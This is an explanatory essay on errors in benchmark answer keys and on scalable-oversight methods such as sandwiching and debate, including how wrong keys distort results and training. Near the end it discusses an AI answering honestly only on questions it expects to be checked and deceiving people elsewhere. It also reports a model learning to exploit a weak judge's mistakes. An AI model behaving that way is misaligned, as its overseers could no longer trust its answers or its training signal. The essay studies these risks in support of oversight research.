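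*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used an AI auditor to check four medical benchmarks. The auditor received questions in a shuffled order without seeing how twelve models had answered them. After a second review, it judged 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed to be faulty. Only 18 of the 65 had a plainly wrong answer in the key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. As a comparison, the auditor also checked a random sample of 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, and it found no faults in them.

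This is encouraging, but finding no faults in 60 questions is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%. The auditor was also a language model and could have made the same mistakes as the twelve models. A human specialist would have been a more independent check.

Flagged items may also contain only a small part of the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better reply. Its method flagged 450 pairs (about 5%), which were found to be faulty about 1.7 times as often as random pairs. At that ratio, the flagged pairs would include only about 9% of all faulty pairs.

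Auditors who check a random sample still miss the errors they can't recognise. Planting known errors directly measures how often this happens. Suppose organisers take 20 questions whose answers they are sure of, replace those answers with wrong ones, and mix the questions in with the rest. If the auditors catch 16, their detection rate is 80%. If they also find 40 genuine errors, there are probably about 50 in total (40/0.8).

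Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which puts the total between 43 and 71. With 80 of 100 planted errors caught, the range for the total would narrow to about 46 to 56.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. An auditor may catch every flipped sign but miss an unstated convention or a theorem that doesn't quite apply. Errors that the organisers have already found and corrected in similar questions work well, as long as the corrections aren't public. Organisers should also include some questions with proven answers, to measure how often the auditors reject a correct key.

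The auditing models should be as unrelated as possible to the models that will be scored. An auditor from another company is better than one from the same family, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it may still share many of the scored models' errors. Evidence from outside the models, such as the published papers that FutureHouse's search agent found, helps more.

People should also check an AI auditor's findings, because models' accuracy in judging question quality varies. The Stanford researchers found that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision among the first 100 in GSM8K, but nearly all the faults there were grading problems. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 19 kinds of writing fault in multiple-choice questions, and even the best model agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa = 0.53).

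Repairs to a test also need checking. MMLU-Pro was meant to improve an older test by adding wrong options written by a language model, but Balepur and colleagues found that it had introduced implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer.

### Estimating the errors still hidden

Two auditors working independently can estimate how many errors they both missed, even if nobody planted errors for them to find. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 study of migrating fish. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts that the mathematician George Pólya proposed it for proofreading in 1975.

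Suppose one auditor finds 30 errors in an answer key, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor caught 18 of the first auditor's 30 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If the 24 errors that the second auditor found are 60% of the total, the total is 40:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four of the estimated 40 remain. The Chapman formula, a common refinement for small samples, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives nearly the same total, 39.8.

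The calculation assumes that errors one auditor misses are no harder than other errors for the second auditor to find. In practice, both tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Their lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, and the calculation overestimates the share of errors they found.

For example, suppose the key really has 60 errors, and 20 of them depend on a recent result that neither auditor knows. Of the other 40, the first auditor finds 30 and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is still 40. Together the auditors find 36 errors, which leaves 24 undetected rather than the four that the estimate implies.

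The bioinformatics audit by Tu and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be with AI auditors. The five models each missed between 11 and 16 of the 24 faults the experts found. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one of the same faults. In fact, there were four faults that no model identified exactly. The numbers are small, but they fit with Kim and colleagues' finding that models share errors.

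False alarms raise the estimate instead. If the first auditor also reports ten errors that aren't real and the second doesn't repeat them, the first list grows to 40, the overlap stays at 18 and the estimate rises to 53. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in wildlife counts, where mistakes in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

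Organisers should therefore settle which reported errors are real before they do the calculation. That decision can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In the audit of chatbot replies, one AI auditor confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of the three auditors agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on only 38.

Once the false alarms are removed, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, especially if both auditors are language models. Pairing a model with a human specialist should bring it closer to the truth, because they are less likely to miss the same errors. For example, five models noticed the dropped samples that the experts missed.

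## What do uncertain answers mean for supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors?

Errors that auditors miss stay in the answer key and can mislead researchers who study scalable oversight, the search for ways people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually test a method by having people or weaker models use it on questions with known answers, then counting how often their answers match the key. If the key is wrong, researchers may reject a method that works or adopt one that doesn't.

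### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed an experiment called sandwiching, named for the AI system's position between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, without help from a doctor or a textbook. Doctors grade the advice only at the end. If it is as good as their own, the untrained people's method worked even though they could not judge the advice themselves.

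Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of this problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. They got 75.4% right with the model's help, compared with 57.2% for participants working unaided and 65.6% for the model at its best. On questions about a short story that participants didn't have time to read in full, the model's help raised their score from 48.6% to 76.8%.

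No experts took part in this experiment. Bowman and colleagues marked the responses against the existing answer keys, which is much cheaper but leaves nobody to notice an error in the key. They also revealed the official answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising an AI on a question that nobody has answered doesn't get this feedback.

Sandwiching needs questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else reliably can. If the judge already knows the answer, the experiment can't show whether the method helped, so Bowman and colleagues left out the two of their ten participants who beat the model unaided, with scores of 84% and 89%. If nobody knows the answer, researchers can't mark the judge's answers.

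GPQA's questions target this gap, and experts answered far more of them correctly than non-experts with web access. But non-experts can also disagree often with an answer key because the key is wrong. Researchers who select questions that their judges get "wrong" will therefore collect errors in the key, as HLE's difficulty filter does, unless they also require independent experts to agree with the key.

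### Debate and critique

Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks one. Proponents hope that a model defending the truth can expose flaws the judge would have missed. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

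Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

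Later experiments show more clearly when debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose 6.9% after a debate and fell 1.3% after a consultancy.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The improvement from debate was large, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that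 drop could be due to chance.

The statements concern documented facts, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, so the answer key is probably reliable. But a judge could look up many of these answers, which makes the experiment a less realistic test of supervising an AI at the limits of expert knowledge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) faced the same trade-off. They surveyed the available benchmarks and found most either too easy for current models or too noisily labelled. They chose programming problems and visual logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. One model proposed a solution, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

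Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model pairings tested, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The main change was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single good critique may provide most of the benefit.

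Researchers without a reliable answer key sometimes use a stronger model as the standard. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly, but that GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of the verdicts GPT-3.5 Turbo gave when criticising answers. This suggests that criticising answers can be much easier than producing them. But GPT-5.4 also decided which answers were correct, so any mistake the two models shared counted as a success.

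*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets of long solutions that human experts have either confirmed or marked to show the errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Because the errors are marked, researchers can check whether a critic found the actual flaw instead of relying on a right-or-wrong verdict, which could be a lucky guess.

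Even here, neither clinician matched the official answer on 97 of 319 medical questions (30%). As with GPQA, some of those disagreements may be the clinicians' mistakes. Experts also found it hard to pinpoint the error in some solutions, even when they had both the flawed answer and the correct one. A language model decided whether a critic's objection matched the marked error, and it may also have made mistakes.

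By early 2025, leading models matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of these datasets. Researchers can still use the datasets to study weak judges, but they need harder ones to test whether a method keeps working as AI systems improve.

### How wrong keys distort the results

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers and is right on a share q of the questions. A share ρ of the reference answers are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the judge's. The judge gets a point for being right where the key is right, and also for being wrong where the key is wrong:

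measured accuracy = q(1 − ρ) + (1 − q)ρ

If the answer key's error rate, ρ, is 15%, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 78%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 71%. A method that improved judges by ten points would appear to improve them by only seven. In general, the key's errors multiply every difference between methods by 1 − 2ρ.

This makes a real improvement much harder to detect. With a perfect key, an experiment needs about 200 judgements per method for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 80% to 90% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 15% of the key wrong, it needs about 600. The smaller measured difference alone would double the number. The rest of the increase comes from the measured scores being closer to 50%, where chance variation is greater. Human judgements are expensive to collect, and Carro and colleagues had 507 across all five of their human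 experiments.

If researchers knew ρ, they could correct the score:

q = (measured accuracy − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

But they seldom know ρ precisely. If ρ is between 11% and 20%, the plausible range for HLE, a measured accuracy of 78% could mean a true accuracy between 86% and 97%.

The bigger danger is that the judge and the key share a misconception. The author of a question and the person judging the debate may have learned the same outdated "fact". If one method corrects such beliefs and another reinforces them, the experiment can favour the wrong one. Suppose that two methods produce these results on 1,000 questions:

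| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, where the key is right (850 questions) | 765 | 748 |
| Judge right, where the key is wrong (150 questions) | 135 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Measured accuracy | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Method A makes judges more accurate on both kinds of question, but it loses a point each time it corrects a judge's mistake that is also in the answer key. Under method B, judges give the key's wrong answer on 90 questions, and the method gets a point for each one. Researchers would choose method B, and collecting more judgements would only make them more confident in that choice.

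Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept a model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar AI judges discuss a question, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

A wrong answer key can also change the debate itself. Experimenters often use the key to decide which debater argues for the truth. If the key is wrong, the debater assigned to be honest defends a falsehood while the assigned deceiver argues for the correct answer. Experimenters then count a judge who sees through the false argument as deceived. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting both models argue for the answer they believed, although a wrong key would still have affected the marking.

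### Training on a partly wrong key

Developers also use answer keys to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training on a question works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several responses.
2. A grader compares each with the reference answer and gives it 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.
3. The training program makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and those below it less likely.

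If the reference answer is wrong and none of the model's eight responses match it, they all score 0. No response is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If two responses give the same wrong answer as the reference, training makes that answer more likely and the other six responses less likely, even if all six are correct.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls wrong answers "inactive" if the model never produces them and "active" if it sometimes does. Inactive errors don't teach the model anything false, but they still waste training. In an experiment with 800 mathematics questions, a small model averaged 44.5% on six tests after training with 10% inactive errors, and 36.1% after training with 50%.

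The errors left in HLE are probably mostly inactive at first, because HLE's filter kept questions on which models disagreed with the key. Active errors are a greater risk when a language model wrote the key or helped correct it, since the model being trained may make the same mistakes.

Wrong rewards did little harm in some experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and randomly reversed the marking of whole groups of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct marking, and with 30% reversed, within about two. The margin of error at 20% allowed for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

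They also trained a model on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on GPQA Diamond. Its best score rose from 54.0% before training to 60.0% with the original marking and 60.3% with the marking reversed for 30% of groups. They ran each setting only once. The "noise-free" run with the original marking may also have contained noise, because its 250 training questions had not qualified for Diamond, in some cases because experts had disagreed with the answer key.

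These results don't apply directly to wrong answer keys. Plesner and colleagues chose again in each round which groups to reverse, so a problem marked wrongly in one round would probably be marked correctly in the next. On average, this multiplies the model's learning signal by 1 − 2ρ, just as it shrinks the differences between judges, but the signal still points in the right direction. A wrong reference answer stays wrong in every round, so repetition reinforces the error.

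Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of persistent errors in training answers. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong mathematics answers did nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. For some questions, the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

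After the correct answers were removed, training on the remaining wrong ones gave scores 8 to 10 points lower than training on a clean key. The model did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points to 9.8.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human errors, using a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples (62%). Models trained on the original examples scored about 6 to 12 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. The test answers had been corrected separately, so the models were not scored against the same faulty answers.

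Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and answer keys and concluded that most apparent contradictions among their findings come from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score if training stops at a fixed point. Wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes steadily reduce accuracy. The evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

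*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for when errors stop slowing learning and start to reverse it:

J = 1 − (share of wrong responses accepted) − (share of correct responses rejected)

The model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. For a key with 15% wrong answers, J is about 0.7 or more across all the questions, so training should still improve the model overall. But on a question where the key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct response, so J is zero if the model never gives the key's answer and negative if it sometimes does. A model can therefore get better at a subject overall while becoming more likely to repeat particular mistakes in the key.

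Developers can also train a model on a judge's verdicts instead of an answer key, and oversight methods such as debate would matter most in that case. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These thresholds may not hold elsewhere, but they show how much a faulty key could matter when developers choose a judge. If 15% of the key were wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 92% would score about 79%, which is in the range that made the model worse.

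*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its answers got worse. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. The researchers could see the difference because they had correct answers to compare with the judge's verdicts. If they had relied on the judge alone, the rising rewards in the training run without debate would have looked like progress.

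### Does success carry over to questions that nobody can answer?

Scalable oversight methods matter most on questions without known answers, but researchers test them on questions whose answers are known. Cotra argues in an essay that this is less of a problem than it seems. If a method helps people at several skill levels match those above them, in several subjects, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the AI goes from slightly worse than the best human expert to slightly better. This assumes that the experts' knowledge has not leaked into the tools that the less skilled people use.

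The argument is fairly strong for a small step in skill but weaker for a large one, because a trend across skill levels can change. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled how well a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one in four games. An overseer's skill at a game rises with its general ability, but only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau it can't do the task at all, and on the upper one extra ability no longer helps. Measurements taken between the plateaus don't show where the upper one begins.

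Engels also estimated how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with that advantage would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games, and the rates fell further for stronger systems. The measured trend gives some reason to expect oversight to get harder, even within the limits of human knowledge.

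Errors in the answer key can also create a false trend. Suppose a method gives judges a true accuracy of 90% at every level of difficulty, but the share of wrong reference answers rises from 2% on easy questions to 10% on hard ones and 25% on the hardest. Measured accuracy on two-option questions would fall from 88% to 82% to 70%, so the method would seem to get worse as questions got harder. If the judges' errors increasingly matched those in the key, measured accuracy could stay steady while true accuracy fell.

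Lean can confirm a proof that no person has fully understood, so formally checked mathematics offers a way past the limits of expertise. Researchers could show judges the written argument and a debate about it, hide the result of the Lean check, and see whether the judges reach the right verdict. OpenAI's October release already provides plenty of material. The researchers would also need convincing flawed arguments, because otherwise judges could do well by approving everything. Success would be good evidence about supervision in mathematics, but it might not carry over to a medical forecast or a plan for a new policy, which a judge may not be able to check step by step like a proof.

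Researchers could also test judges on questions whose answers arrive later. In July 2026 nobody knew whether the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was true. If researchers had held debates about it then and recorded the judges' verdicts, they could have marked those verdicts in December, after OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. A judge could get one such question right by luck, so a useful test would need dozens. It would also cover only questions that someone settled in time, which are probably easier to judge than those that stay open.

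Supervision may also not require any one person to know the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can't pick the correct option but can rule one out. A heart specialist, for example, may not recognise a rare disease but may be sure that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will choose the ruled-out option a third of the time. If it chooses ruled-out options on 10% of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 30%.

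When specialists can rule out some wrong answers, researchers can estimate a model's accuracy without reference answers. But the specialists must be right about what they rule out, and the estimate is biased if they tend to rule out the obviously wrong options, which a good model would avoid anyway. The method also doesn't work on questions so far beyond human knowledge that nobody can rule out anything.

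Critics of extrapolation point out that people have long depended on experts they can't check. One reader of Cotra's essay gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The reader argued that even after centuries of this practice, an owner who knows the law would usually get a much better contract than one who doesn't. The comparison is imperfect, because the owner can't run the same negotiation a thousand times and study the results, but it is a reason to doubt that researchers have overlooked a simple method.

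A more serious objection is that an AI system might behave differently when people can't check its answers. Cotra concedes that sandwiching does not directly address a system that acts helpfully during training and causes harm later. If such a system could tell which questions had known answers, it could get excellent test results by answering those honestly, then deceive people on the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research could pass extensive human checks, indicate strongly that a new model is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong. Either ordinary mistakes or deception could cause this.

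Researchers could secretly include questions that only they can check. This would make it riskier for a system to be honest only when it expects to be checked, provided the system can't recognise those questions. That becomes harder to guarantee as systems learn more about what people know.

Judges' confidence cannot replace an answer key either. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the combined vote of participants helped by the model reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 MMLU questions. The vote matched the key on 81% of them. The key may have been wrong on some of the other 19%, but without it nobody would have known there was anything to check.
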